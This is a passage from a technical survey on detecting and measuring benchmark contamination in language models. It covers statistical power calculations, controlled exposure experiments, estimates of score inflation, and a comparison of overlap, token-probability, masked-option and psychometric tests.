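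With m items, exposure shifts the average score by α × e × √m standard errors. A false-positive rate of 5% puts the threshold at 1.645 standard errors, and 80% power requires a shift 0.84 above that. The total is 2.486, so the number of items needed is approximately

m = (2.486 / (αe))²

With an efficacy of 0.5, the test needs about 99 items if half of the benchmark was in the model's training data, and about 2,470 if a tenth was. The table uses the same formula to show the smallest share of exposed items that a test could detect in real benchmarks.

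| Benchmark | Items | Efficacy 0.5 | Efficacy 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME, one year | 30 | 91% | 45% |
| GPQA Diamond | 198 | 35% | 18% |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 22% | 11% |
| GSM8K test set | 1,319 | 14% | 7% |
| MMLU | 14,042 | 4% | 2% |

These figures assume that the investigator knows the average score on unseen items. Usually the investigator has to estimate it from a limited set of clean items. With 250 clean items, detecting exposure to half of the benchmark takes about 164 benchmark items instead of 99. Exposure to a tenth would be undetectable at this power, however many benchmark items the investigator used.

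Shihab and colleagues also derive a limit for every possible test. It depends on ρ, a measure of how strongly the model's behaviour on seen items differs from its behaviour on unseen ones, which is always at least as large as e. No test can have power greater than its false-positive rate plus

½ × √((1 + α²ρ²)ᵐ − 1)

This comes to 0.27 when ρ = 0.5 and a tenth of 100 items are exposed. Any test with a 5% false-positive rate would therefore miss the exposure at least two-thirds of the time. If exposure leaves no trace in the behaviour the investigator can observe, ρ is zero and adding items does not help.

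The sample-size formula gave too few items when Shihab and colleagues tested it. They trained small open models further on a random half of a text collection and used the other half as clean text, so that the two halves differed only in exposure. Nine of these experiments passed their validity checks. The formula gave between 14 and 72 items for detecting a 20% share of exposed text with 80% power, but actual power was between 1% and 74%. In the eight experiments where they could measure the required number of items, the formula gave 54% to 86% of it.

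The formula relies on the normal distribution, which describes averages poorly when the sample is small, and the test was stricter than its nominal 5%. The researchers consider these the likely causes but did not measure their effects separately. Simulating the whole test with scores from texts known to be clean or exposed worked better. This method achieved 79% to 92% power in eight experiments and produced no sample size in the ninth, where the formula had led to 1% power. The figure of 99 items is therefore best read as a minimum.

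How well a test detects contamination also depends on the form of exposure. In a separate experiment, Shihab and colleagues added four copies of each reading question to the further training of a 160-million-parameter model, and compared it with an otherwise identical model trained without them. Exact copies shifted the token-probability score by 1.01 standard deviations, paraphrases by 0.70 and copies with the word order shuffled by 0.44. Training on the answers alone shifted it by −0.01, which is indistinguishable from no effect and agrees with the result from Yax and colleagues.

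Outsiders can rarely use these calculations on a closed model, because they don't know of any texts it was trained on. They can guess an efficacy and calculate the result, as in the table, but they cannot check the guess. Shihab and colleagues did not run any of their tests on closed or recent models.

### From exposure to score inflation

Knowing exactly which items a model saw does not show how much they raised its score. The MMLU study estimates that contamination added four points to average accuracy. It calculated this figure by multiplying the models' accuracy (0.74) by the share of questions found on the web (13.8%) and by a fixed factor of 0.4, not by comparing scores.

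Singh's LeakScale experiment, which scored the same tasks with and without exposure, shows why a fixed factor is unreliable. The table gives the gains in percentage points on the original tasks and on versions in which Singh reworded the tasks or renamed their tables, columns and data fields.

| Model and language | Original task | Reworded | Renamed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, SQL | 3.2 | 3.2 | 3.3 |
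| Mistral 7B, Python | 7.2 | 7.5 | 2.8 |
| Gemma 4 31B, SQL | 10.7 | 10.3 | 5.6 |
| Gemma 4 31B, Python | 4.3 | 4.1 | 4.5 |

For both models, the training data contained each answer 64 times, in two formats. Yet Gemma's gain on the SQL tasks was more than three times Mistral's, while its gain on the Python tasks was smaller than Mistral's. The 95% intervals for all 12 gains exclude zero, but they do not account for variation between training runs, because Singh trained only one pair of adapters for each model and language.

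The gains after rewording also make accuracy drops on reworded questions a less reliable sign of memorisation. In the MMLU study, GPT-4o rewrote 100 questions, and average accuracy across the six models fell by 5.1 points on paraphrases and by 7 points on versions that described the main subject indirectly instead of naming it. The study treats such drops as a sign of memorisation, but a question that hides its subject may just be harder. GPT-4o's own accuracy rose by 8.9 points on the paraphrases it had written. Stable accuracy would not have ruled out memorisation either.

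Exposure, verbatim recall and score inflation therefore need different tests. To establish exposure, an investigator can search the training data or look for a planted signal. Completion and masked-option tests measure recall of the text, but an adapter trained only on answers may fail them and still score higher on the benchmark. Measuring inflation requires an estimate of what the model would have scored without exposure, either from a controlled experiment like Singh's or from secure items, as in ConStat.

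### Comparison with the psychometric tools

| Test | Access needed | Main assumption | Where the false-positive rate comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text overlap | Training data | Copies keep the original wording | Checking matches by hand |
| Token probability | Probabilities of the item's tokens | Seen and unseen items are otherwise alike | Matched clean items |
| Masked option | Replies | Clean models can rarely guess the option | Matched clean items |
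| Item order | Probabilities of long passages | The original order was random | Random shuffles |
| DyePack | Answers | The model trained on the planted items | The owner's random draw |
| Omega, with errors in the key | Answers | The response model predicts wrong answers correctly | Answers from clean models |
| Secure items | Answers | Any difference in difficulty is known | Sampling error in both scores |
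| Person-fit | Answers | The IRT model fits, and only some items were memorised | The IRT model or known clean models |

The psychometric tests need only a model's answers, which any service provides, while token-probability and item-order tests need probabilities that many services withhold. Masked-option tests also work on closed models and, unlike omega, can detect memorisation when the answer key contains no errors.

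Omega and the masked-option test both depend on estimates of how a clean model would behave, although their methods differ. Omega needs the probability that a clean model chooses each wrong answer, and the masked-option test needs the probability that it guesses the hidden text. Models that finished training before the benchmark appeared can provide both estimates, if they are similar enough to the suspect model. New items provide another baseline for the masked-option test, but they must be comparable to the old ones, as secure items must. Matching them on difficulty is not enough, because a new question can be exactly as hard as an old one and still have wording that is easier to complete.

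Exam programmes control error more strictly, choosing a false-positive rate and deriving the threshold from it. Several of the machine-learning tests use fixed cut-offs, such as CoDeC's 80% or the overlap score of 0.4 that Sun and colleagues used for masked options. A fixed cut-off has no known error rate until someone tries it on clean models. LLM Dataset Inference calculates a probability, but Zarzecki and colleagues used a limit of 10%, which would produce about ten false flags per 100 clean datasets even with a perfectly matched reference set. Omega and person-fit have formal error rates, but those rates are unreliable when the response model is wrong.

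None of the tests that examine a model's behaviour is reliable against a developer who deliberately tries to evade it.

*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of problems in model evaluation, recommends that auditors record what kind of contamination they looked for, what access they had and which data they used to calibrate the test. They should also report a false-positive analysis and the time between the benchmark's release and the end of the model's training. If training ended before the release, any flag is probably false unless the items had been public earlier.
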